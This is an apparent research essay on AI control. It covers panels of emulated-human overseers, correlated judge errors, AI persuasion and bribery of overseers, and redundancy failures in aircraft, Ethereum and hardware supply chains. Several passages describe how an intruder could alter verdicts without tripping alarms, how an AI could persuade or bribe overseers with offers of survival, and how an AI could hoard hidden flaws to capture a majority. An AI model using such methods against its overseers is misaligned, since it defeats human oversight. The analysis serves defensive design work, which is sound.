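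Even if beliefs and intentions are the right level of description, nobody knows how to read them from a simulated brain, and repairing a replica as BASE does would also require writing them into one. The designers of an emulation would have to discover which data matter, which the designers of a file system can simply decide. Emulations of different people don't have corresponding synapses, so a common description of their minds would have to be at this higher level. Operators could ask the overseers what they believe, but an intruder who can change a verdict can probably change those answers too.

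### Honest disagreement

Copies of one person also become slightly different people as they have different experiences. An overseer that has just caught a clever deception may be more suspicious than a copy that spent the week on routine cases. Something similar happened on a small scale with Pauli's exact copy, where runs of the same program that settled into different rhythms also ended up with different patterns of connection strengths.

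Operators would therefore have to tolerate some disagreement. Suppose two honest copies disagree on 5 per cent of cases. In a batch of 1,000 cases they would disagree about 50 times, but chance could easily make it 40 or 60. If the alarm goes off at 71 disagreements, honest copies will trigger it in about 0.2 per cent of batches. An intruder who reversed ten of one copy's verdicts in a batch would raise the expected number of disagreements to 59, which would trigger the alarm in only about 5 per cent of batches. Reversing a single verdict would be practically undetectable this way.

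The other overseers could still outvote the altered copy. But the alarm would probably not go off, so the intruder could keep control of that copy while working on the next. Gutzen and colleagues argue that how much two simulations may differ depends on their intended use. For overseers, even a small permitted difference could include the one approval the intruder wants.

Restarting every copy from the same saved state would limit the drift and allow a stricter alarm, but copies with the same experiences are more likely to fall for the same deception.

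## Experiments on whether different judges make the same mistakes

Two copies of one person with the same memories will usually misjudge a case in the same way. A second copy can expose tampering with the first, but it does almost nothing to improve the judgment. Emulations of different people might catch one another's mistakes, but how often depends on how much people's errors overlap. Researchers can measure this overlap by giving many judges the same questions.

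### How many judges a panel is worth

A common summary is the effective number of judges. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if knowing that one judge is wrong does not help predict whether the other is, and 1 if they are always wrong together. A panel of n judges then carries about as much statistical information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.25, three judges are worth two and ten are worth about three. No panel, however large, is worth more than 1/ρ, or four. Exact copies have a ρ of 1, so any number of them is worth one judge.

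In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compares people and AI models on three sets of language questions. Two sets ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. Ten human answers drawn at random for each question were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a ρ of 0.08 to 0.16. Nine AI models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5, with a ρ of 0.33 to 0.39. If the human figures applied to overseers, three different people would be worth 2.3 to 2.6 independent judges.

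That figure is probably too optimistic. The majority's answer counts as correct, so the figure excludes mistakes that most people make, which are the ones that defeat a vote. Kohli also drew the ten answers from a common pool instead of following particular people from question to question. The figure therefore reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and would not reveal a weakness that some people share.

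The effective number can also be misleading when a few judges share a weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose three of five overseers always fail together and the other two fail independently. Three of the ten pairs are correlated, so the average ρ is 0.3 and the effective number is 2.3. But the three form a majority, so the panel fails exactly as often as one overseer. Hossain and colleagues found that when they concentrated errors in a small group of AI judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

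### Shared errors among AI models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale, comparing the multiple-choice answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 13 and 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the team allowed for shared developers and similar size.

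One pair of models, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no public connection between them. A match that close suggests a common origin. Operators could use the same comparison to look for hidden connections between supposedly separate AI overseers.

Kim's measure does not work for verdicts, because two overseers who both wrongly approve an action have necessarily given the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

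CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges of a given accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and there are only two possible answers, both are right on 81 per cent of cases and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, CAPA is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. For two judges with the same error rate who can only approve or refuse, CAPA equals ρ. When there are more options, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it can use the probability that a model assigns to each option.

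By this measure, too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model as correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the same test and the Llama model 51 per cent. An AI overseer might therefore be lenient towards an AI that makes similar mistakes.

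### What the 2026 studies add

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a set of questions where the judge picks the better of two AI responses. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. On a second set, about safety, the models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time.

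Kohli's nine older models were sometimes wrong even when they were unanimous. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main set, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72 to 69 per cent.

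How much a panel gains from variety is less clear. In Hossain's study, the judges closest to being copies were two trained from the same model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions, reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those values, three judges from the same family are worth 1.5 independent judges, and three from different families are worth 1.8. Kohli's main test found a smaller gap, with correlations of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Exact copies of an emulation would be more alike than any of these pairs.

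Larger differences between judges helped more. In Hossain's tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93.3 per cent, so the small models' independence did not fully make up for their weaker judgment. Human and AI overseers on one panel might complement each other in the same way, though nobody knows how closely an emulation's errors would match an AI's.

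### From AI judges to human minds

The table applies these correlations to overseers who each wrongly approve 1 per cent of harmful proposals. Two such overseers both approve a harmful proposal with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | What three judges are worth | Harmful proposals that two overseers both approve, per million |
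|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 3.0 | 100 |
| People, lowest estimate | 0.08 | 2.6 | 900 |
| People, highest estimate | 0.16 | 2.3 | 1,700 |
| Nine AI models from seven families | 0.39 | 1.7 | 4,000 |
| Three leading AI models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 5,600 |
| Exact copies | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

Even on the lowest estimate for humans, a joint mistake is nine times as likely as it would be if errors were independent. Still, two different people would both approve a harmful proposal only about a sixth to a tenth as often as two copies of one person. These figures assume that a correlation measured on questions that AI judges got wrong 7 to 36 per cent of the time also holds for rare mistakes.

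The correlations between language models' errors probably do not carry over to people, because the models learn from much the same text, whereas people have different upbringings and jobs. But people have similar brains, and emulations of them would also share any errors in the neuron model and learning rules.

The link between accuracy and shared errors may also hold for people, since van der Meulen found something similar in human-written programs. If it does, a panel of the best available judges would be less varied than its members' biographies suggest. The cause of the link is uncertain. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for weaker models, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on the main set of questions.

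### Persuasion

An AI that can persuade the overseer can change its verdict without tampering with any machine. Checks on the software would find nothing wrong, because the emulation would be working as designed.

AI models are already more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes, moved them by 8.3 points, and AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI increased charity donations, relative to a conversation on an unrelated topic, by more than three times as much as professional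 fundraisers did.

Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. When the researchers limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Operators could put the same limits on what an AI submits to overseers, but it would still be as persuasive as the best debaters, and a short submission might leave out evidence the overseers need.

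AI persuasion looks weaker outside such experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has carried over to the real world.

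An overseer has less protection than an ordinary user because an overseer has to read the AI's case as part of the job. The 21-point result is therefore the more relevant one, although it comes from members of the public discussing politics. An overseer would have more time, could check the AI's claims against other evidence, and would know that the AI wanted approval.

Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them may not help overseers much. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, reports that telling people the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The estimate was imprecise, and the data are consistent with the warning reducing an effect of roughly ten points by up to six. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of British policy issues, reports that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion.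 One version of its warning also showed people the chatbot's exact instructions, but overseers would rarely have such specific information about the AI.

Operators also can't simply choose people who are impossible to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, the AI's success at persuasion depended mainly on evidence and reasoned argument, and an overseer who ignored those would be useless.

When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline helps little if the overseer has already approved an irreversible action. Restoring an overseer from a saved state would erase the effect at once, but the AI could repeat the argument.

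### Whether one argument moves different people alike

Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a draft of a book on political persuasion, that information moves nearly everyone's opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount, however different their initial opinions. If people instead responded to arguments in very different ways, an AI would need a separate argument for each overseer.

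In one of his experiments, members of the public and policy professionals read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Before any persuasion, Republicans and Democrats among the public differed by more than one point on a seven-point scale, and those among the professionals differed by about 2.5 points. In both samples, the article moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and one point. Hackenburg and colleagues found similarly consistent effects across groups. AI models were significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups examined, and people who knew more about the issue were only slightly harder to persuade.

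Different people can still reach different verdicts because their initial ratings differ. Suppose three overseers rate a harmful proposal at 30, 40 and 45 out of 100 and approve anything above 50. An argument that adds 13 points to every rating pushes the second and third above 50, so the proposal passes by majority vote but fails if approval has to be unanimous. If all three overseers were copies of one person, they would all refuse if that person were the first overseer and all approve if it were the second or third. Operators can't know in advance who will be most sceptical of a particular proposal, so choosing different people improves the chance of including someone who would refuse it. This helps most when the voting rule is strict.

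These experiments compare averages for groups, so they cannot show that every individual's judgment shifts by the same amount. Once a living person has heard an argument, no one can observe how they would have judged the case without it. With an emulation, operators or an AI with a stolen copy could run the same saved state twice, once with the argument and once without, and measure the argument's effect on that person directly.

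### Agreement by choice

Overseers could also approve a harmful action together because they want to. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies made from one saved state would share the same motives and could cooperate without laws or contracts to enforce their promises. Testing and frequent resets would keep those motives stable. He thinks such copies could staff a trustworthy police force or bureaucracy, but could also make a tyranny permanent. If copies on a panel of overseers came to want something their operators did not, they could work towards it together, perhaps without communicating.

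The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination. He pointed out that evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. As copies adapt to different tasks, their values may diverge, and detecting and correcting this could be expensive. He thought that property rights and contracts would deliver most of the same gains more cheaply.

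Hanson mainly disputed that such groups would grow to the size of a civilisation. He accepted that copies trained for the same work would coordinate a bit better than other workers. A panel of four or seven overseers doing identical work is the kind of small group where he expected loyalty to succeed, so operators can take little reassurance from his reply.

The self-interest that *AGI and Lock-in* describes might keep copies from uniting, but they may still behave alike even when their interests conflict. If an AI privately offers each copy the same reward for its approval, copies in the same state will all accept or all refuse. Different people may respond differently, so the AI has to find an offer that tempts enough of them.

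If copies of one person might all defect together, operators can include only one copy of each person in a group of replicas designed to withstand one bad member.

Shulman proposed mixed inspection teams for a related problem, in which two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different person, want to enforce a treaty. The teams would have members from both sides and run inside a program that protected them from tampering. Each member could alert the outside world independently. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and the teams would regularly be reset to saved versions of themselves. Most of this would suit a panel of overseers too, but overseers chosen by one operator might lack the rivalry that gives each side in Shulman's teams a reason to watch the other.

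### The character of the people copied

Emulating a mix of people as overseers helps only if enough of them are trustworthy. Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading*, an essay on AI and ethics, that having human desires is very different from wanting what is good for other people. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks and police, and very few autocrats have served their citizens well. An emulation would be self-interested in the same way. He concludes that even emulations of the best people could not safely hold superhuman power.

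An overseer needs much less power than the emulations Dearnaley fears, which can make themselves more intelligent and compete to rule. Overseers who can only approve or refuse could not seize much by themselves, though they could take bribes for their approval, and whoever bribed them might be able to do far more. Requiring unanimity would make bribery harder, but it would also let any one overseer demand favours in return for not blocking everything.

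Emulating different people, rather than running copies of one person, reduces the risk from an individual's bad character. Suppose one in ten candidates who pass every test would still accept a certain bribe. If operators run three copies of one candidate, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three would accept it. If they choose three candidates independently, the chance is 2.8 per cent that a majority would accept and 0.1 per cent that all three would.

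A majority vote doesn't help if the bribe is something nearly everyone wants. Emulations whose operators regularly erase their memories, and could delete them at any time, might all want a guarantee of survival. If nine in ten would approve a harmful action in return for that guarantee, a majority of three different people would almost always approve it. Shulman suggests choosing people who don't mind deletion because they regard a recent copy as a continuation of themselves. That would remove one motive but fill the panel with people who hold the same unusual view of death.

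## The record of aircraft and blockchain networks

Theory and experiments suggest that replicas should differ from one another, and years of ordinary use in airliners and blockchains have tested that idea. Airbus airliners have flown with two deliberately different kinds of flight computer since 1988. The Ethereum blockchain runs on several programs that separate teams wrote from one specification. In both, a fault has sometimes disabled every replica of one kind while the others kept working. On Ethereum, faults have also affected several kinds at once.

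### Different computers on one aircraft

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the rudder and other control surfaces. The Airbus A320 has five of these computers, and any one of them can keep it flying safely. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* that Thomson-CSF built two of them around the 68010 microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the other three around the 80186. The two kinds also follow different functional specifications, which goes further than N-version programming. The larger A330 and A340 have three primary computers, which run elaborate control rules, and two secondary computers, which run simpler ones.

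Airbus computers check their own results instead of voting. Each has two halves with different software, one that gives commands and one that checks them. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects and the next one in a fixed order takes over. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for harmless differences, such as those caused by the halves running slightly out of step, but low enough to catch dangerous ones.

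The Boeing 777 uses voting. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three primary flight computers that all calculate the same commands. The system uses the middle of the three values, so one wildly wrong computer cannot move the aircraft. If overseers can only approve or refuse a proposal, the middle value is the majority verdict. If they instead rated its danger from 0 to 100, one captured overseer out of three could not push the middle rating outside the range of the two honest ones.

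Each 777 computer contains three processors of different makes: an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, Garlington (1996), an engineer at Lockheed, recalled that all three ran the same source code, translated by three different compilers. If he remembered correctly, the design guards against a flaw in a chip or a compiler but not against a mistake in the source code. Writing separate source code for each processor would have added work to a project that was already behind. The final version of the key flight-control software arrived 11 months late, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995).

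*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes two flights on which having different computers helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one kind overheated and stopped, because their batch contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, a fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. The fleet had flown more than 40 million hours by then, so such events were rare. Both faults were in the hardware, so they are not evidence that different software helped.

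Keeping the computers different has become harder because fewer companies now make electronic components. Two design teams that choose their parts separately will probably pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams decide together which parts each will use. Operators who want to run their overseers on different hardware would need similar coordination.

### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. It had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The official inquiry found that the standby unit failed first and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

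Both units had tried to store a number related to horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number came from a routine that aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept the routine from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late pause in the countdown. On Ariane 4 the number stayed small, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The designers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to save processing time and partly because they believed the other three could never grow too large.

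The error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error. This rule makes sense if errors come from broken hardware, because the backup probably still works. Here it shut down two units with working hardware. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and steered hard to correct a deviation that had not happened.

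The inquiry recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping. Overseers should usually do the opposite, because refusing an action is normally safe, whereas a rocket in flight cannot safely stop. The mix-up over the diagnostic data is more relevant to overseers. A voter should accept only messages in the exact form of a verdict, so that it never counts an error report as an approval.

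The software's years of good performance on Ariane 4 had also given false reassurance. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's planned flight path, a test that would have exposed the flaw. Overseers with an excellent record on one AI's proposals could likewise fail together when a new AI submits proposals of a different kind.

### The A330 at Taipei

On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines A330 landed on a wet runway at Taipei's Songshan airport, and within seconds all three of its primary computers shut down. Taiwanese investigators, whose findings AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces, traced the failure to the comparison between each computer's two halves. At touchdown the computers switch to different rules for controlling the aircraft on the ground. The halves of the first computer were unusually far out of sync, and the pilot was moving the rudder pedals,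 so the two halves calculated rudder commands that differed by more than the allowed threshold. The first computer disconnected, and control passed to the second and then the third, which were also out of sync and disconnected too. Technicians later found no fault in the first computer.

The pilots lost the automatic brakes, the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers, which are wing panels that help an aircraft slow down. They braked by foot and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The investigators concluded that in slightly worse conditions the aircraft could have overrun the runway even if the pilots had braked as hard as possible once they noticed the failure. The control surfaces still worked because the secondary computers can run the simpler rules without the primary ones. Having two kinds of computer therefore preserved the steering, but not the spoilers or automatic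 brakes, which depended on the primary computers alone.

Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, points out that the two halves disagreed because they had read different values of the same input, which is the problem Byzantine agreement protocols solve. The incident also shows the risk of automatically shutting out replicas that disagree, because that rule removed three healthy computers almost at once at Taipei. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (September 2025) ordered airlines to upgrade the primary computers on a newer version of the A330 within a year, citing a failure of the same kind.

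Airbus found no other case in 44.3 million flight hours. That record is too short to confirm the reliability regulators demand, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Confirming it from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. Overseers would have a much shorter record. A panel that judged one proposal an hour would judge 8,760 in a year. Even if all of them were harmful and the panel caught every one, the operators could conclude with the same confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in 2,900 harmful proposals.

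All the aircraft and rocket failures were accidents. The Taipei failure required an unusual timing mismatch and a pedal movement at the moment of touchdown, a combination that occurred once in 8.7 million flights. An attacker who could control the timing might cause the failure on every landing.

### Different programs on one network

Every A320 carries the same mixture of computers, so one flaw can still affect the whole fleet. In November 2025 Airbus announced that around 6,000 A320-family aircraft could not fly until airlines had changed the planes' software (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwanese carriers complete Airbus A320 software fix*, 2025). The announcement followed a flight-control malfunction linked to solar flares. On Ethereum, by contrast, each operator chooses which programs to run, so the software varies between operators.

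Ethereum is a public ledger of payments and contracts that no single organisation controls. People who help maintain it deposit some of its currency, ether (ETH), as a stake and run computers called validators. A new block of transactions is due every 12 seconds, and the validators vote on which blocks to accept. Once validators holding two thirds of the stake have backed a block, it becomes final, meaning the network will not normally reverse it. Each validator relies on two programs, a consensus client that handles the votes and an execution client that processes the transactions. Several teams write competing versions of each, which makes Ethereum the largest public combination of Byzantine agreement with independently written software.

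The two-thirds rule comes from the same mathematics as the 3f + 1 bound, so the network can withstand faults in validators that hold less than one third of the stake. The danger from a faulty client therefore depends on how many validators run it.

| Share of stake using the faulty client | If the client stops working | If it accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | Some blocks go missing, but the network keeps finalising others | The remaining validators finalise the valid chain |
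| Between one and two thirds | Nothing becomes final | The network splits into two chains, and at first neither becomes final |
| More than two thirds | Nothing becomes final, and most blocks go missing | The invalid chain becomes final |

When Ethereum blocks stop becoming final, the network gradually reduces the stake of validators that are not voting, until those still voting hold two thirds of the total. This restores finality if the missing validators have crashed, but it can also help a faulty majority. Suppose validators with 56 per cent of the stake run the same client, and it accepts an invalid block. On the invalid chain, the honest 44 per cent count as absent. Once penalties have cut their stake from 44 to 28, the faulty 56 make up two thirds of the total and can finalise the invalid chain. Excluding overseers that seem slow carries the same risk, but Ethereum's gradual penalties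 at least give people time to notice the fault.

### A fault that diversity contained

On 4 December 2025, shortly after an upgrade to the network, nearly every validator using the consensus client Prysm became overloaded. Prysm's developers explain in Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* that some computers had fallen behind and were sending votes that referred to old blocks. To check such a vote, Prysm reconstructed the state of the whole network at the time of the old block, and some machines attempted the same reconstruction more than 700 times at once. The flawed code had run on test networks for a month, but nothing there had triggered the flaw.

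Validator participation fell to 75 per cent, and 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks went missing over about four and a half hours. Validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. The network kept finalizing blocks because validators running other clients still held more than the required two thirds of the stake. Offchain Labs credits the variety of clients for keeping finalization going. Participation was about eight percentage points above the threshold, so if another client with a tenth of the stake had failed at the same time, finalization would have stopped.

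Five days later, the network kept a smaller fault from spreading. BuilderNet (2025), a service that assembles blocks for validators, reported that its software relied on an outdated copy of code from the execution client Reth and had begun producing invalid blocks. Other participants rejected the blocks, and BuilderNet restored full service in about 55 minutes.

The Prysm failure may have made the network more vulnerable to the next one. Offchain Labs reports that, as a result, another consensus client, Lighthouse, may have been running on more than 56 per cent of the network by 12 December 2025. Each operator has a good reason to choose the client that kept working, but if enough of them do so, a single flaw in that client could cause the network to finalise an invalid chain. Organisations that ran overseers would face the same temptation after a failure in one brand of brain simulator.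 Nobody can require Ethereum's operators to use a mixture of clients, but a single organisation that ran the whole panel of overseers could require a mixture of simulators, as Airbus does with its components.

### Faults that several clients shared

Prysm had failed in much the same way in May 2023, with worse results. Validators sent many votes for old blocks, and the clients that tried to reconstruct the network's earlier states ran out of capacity. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes one day and about an hour the next. At the worst point, only 30.7 per cent of validators were taking part. Prysm's failure could not explain the whole drop, because only about a third of the network ran it. Teku, a separately written client, had the same weakness.

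Lighthouse survived because it dropped the troublesome votes. Offchain Labs says this was the better choice on the day but would have made matters worse if the network had really split into rival chains. Lighthouse's developers had chosen differently from other teams about what to sacrifice under heavy load, and a separate team following the same specification might not have made that choice. Variety also contributed to the problem, since Lighthouse was one of the clients that sent votes for old blocks when its execution client stopped responding. Testing each program separately could not have shown how they would behave together.

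The most serious shared error occurred on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, when developers activated the Pectra upgrade there on 24 February 2025. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, three of the five execution client teams had not set the correct address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. This address is different on each Ethereum network. Their clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block, while Erigon and Reth rejected it. The network split, with most validators on the invalid chain.

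According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some of the three clients used a blank address and others used the one from Ethereum's main network. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, different mistakes led to the same failure. But the Holesky mistakes were in a setting rather than in difficult code, so they could have happened however carefully the teams had programmed. Separately built overseers would also depend on settings, such as the key that identifies genuine log files. If several teams left that key blank, an AI might be able to send forged evidence to all their overseers.

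According to Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, developers found the error within an hour, but repairing the clients did not restore the network. Ethereum takes away part of a validator's stake if it signs contradictory votes, so validators keep a record of their past votes to avoid doing so. Many had already voted for the invalid chain, and this record made it harder for them to return to the valid one. In *Holesky invalid block* (2025), a running log for operators, EthStaker first told them not to disable this protection. Four days after the split, with the network still unstable, it told them to remove it. Ethereum's users could still agree to abandon an invalid chain, but the overseers of a laboratory robot cannot reverse a harmful action by agreement once the robot has carried it out.

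Comparing separately written clients also helps developers find errors before they do damage. On 27 February 2025, when Holesky had not yet recovered, a participant in a competition to find flaws in the upgrade reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different answers to a cryptographic calculation. According to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025), Nethermind passed all three test cases in the report and Geth passed only one.

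### Deliberate attacks

In March 2025, someone deliberately exploited an error in Ethereum clients on another test network, Sepolia. Unlike the main network, Sepolia requires a special token for deposits, so each deposit produced an extra record of a token transfer. Geth required every record from the deposit contract to be 576 bytes long and reported an error when it found a 32-byte one (van der Wijden, 2025, *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*). Many execution clients could no longer include transactions in blocks (Beiko, 2025, *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*).

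An unidentified attacker then set off the error repeatedly by sending the contract transfers of zero tokens, as crypto.news' *Ethereum’s Pectra upgrade on Sepolia testnet was targeted by unidentified attacker* reports. Developers prepared a fix in private so that the attacker could not react, and validators had restored normal service about six and a half hours after the upgrade. Beiko says the problem came from Sepolia's particular configuration and could not have happened on the main network.

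The attacker had an easy task, because the error was already visible and the network carried no real money. Nobody is known to have found separate flaws in all of Ethereum's clients and used them together. Thieves and saboteurs have had a strong financial motive to try this on the main network, so their apparent failure is some evidence that it is difficult for people. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that can search several programs for flaws at once. Such an AI could also keep each flaw secret until it had enough to control a majority.

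## Shared parts beneath separately sourced machines

Ethereum's clients sometimes failed together because separate teams got the same setting wrong or handled old votes the same way. Computers from different sellers can fail together simply because they contain many of the same parts. Operators could buy four servers from four companies and still depend on one chip factory, one supplier of firmware (the software built into a machine's circuit boards) and one software library.

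### Every layer needs four sources

A group of 3f + 1 overseers can withstand f captured members. If anyone who compromises a supplier can capture every machine containing that supplier's part, no supplier can safely serve more than f machines. Three suppliers could then cover at most 3f machines, one too few, so operators need at least four suppliers however large the group is. By the same reasoning, a majority vote among 2f + 1 overseers needs at least three suppliers, and a unanimous vote among f + 1 needs at least two.

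Few layers of a modern computer have four sources. The table lists the main sources outside China. The last column assumes operators spread their purchases as evenly as they can.

| Layer | Main sources | Overseers out of four that one source reaches, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | 4 |
| Factories for the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 2 |
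| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 2 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 |
| AI chip designs | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others | 1 |
| Server processor designs | Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM | 1 |
| Boot firmware sold to computer makers | AMI, Insyde, Phoenix | 2 |
| Operating systems for Nvidia's AI chips | Linux, Windows | 2 |
| Compilers for Nvidia, AMD and Intel AI chips | LLVM, on which all three companies build | 4 |

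If tampering from one source reaches two of four overseers, a harmful action still needs a third approval, so one of the two honest overseers would have to approve it by mistake. If it reaches all four, voting gives no protection.

TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and it has made the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Someone who buys chips designed by all four companies will therefore usually get chips made by TSMC. Chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would add another source, but SMIC, like TSMC, depends on ASML machines, although older ones.

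Some layers are more dangerous than others. It is hard to see how sabotaging the machine that prints a chip could give the chip a working backdoor, because the machine prints whatever pattern it receives. Sabotage at the chip factory is more plausible. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a sabotaged processor called A2, which University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016. The sabotage can be as small as a single logic gate, and one factory employee could add it.

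### Processors and memory

Processors from different companies shared Spectre, a family of flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Spectre could let one program read another program's secrets. The researchers confirmed it on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and IBM's Power processors also needed fixes. All these processors used speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts the work early. Their designers had all overlooked the same side effect of this technique, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes in geometry. On an overseer's machine, a flaw like Spectre could expose the overseer's signing key.

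Memory makers have also had a flaw in common. In 2014 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported that a program could alter data it had no permission to write. They found the flaw in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including some from each of the three largest manufacturers. It arose because the industry had generally moved to smaller, more tightly packed memory cells. An emulation's synapses would be stored in memory, so a program exploiting such a flaw could in principle alter the overseer itself.

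Operators may hope to detect such changes with "confidential computing", processor features that shield a program from the rest of the machine and certify which software is running. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that defeated these features on both Intel and AMD processors, which encrypt memory in similar ways. It also undermined Nvidia's version, which relies on the processor to certify the machine. The attack required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, so an AI would need a human helper or a robot in the building. Choosing a different brand of processor would not help against this attack, but housing the overseers in separate buildings with separate staff would.

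### Firmware, updates and libraries

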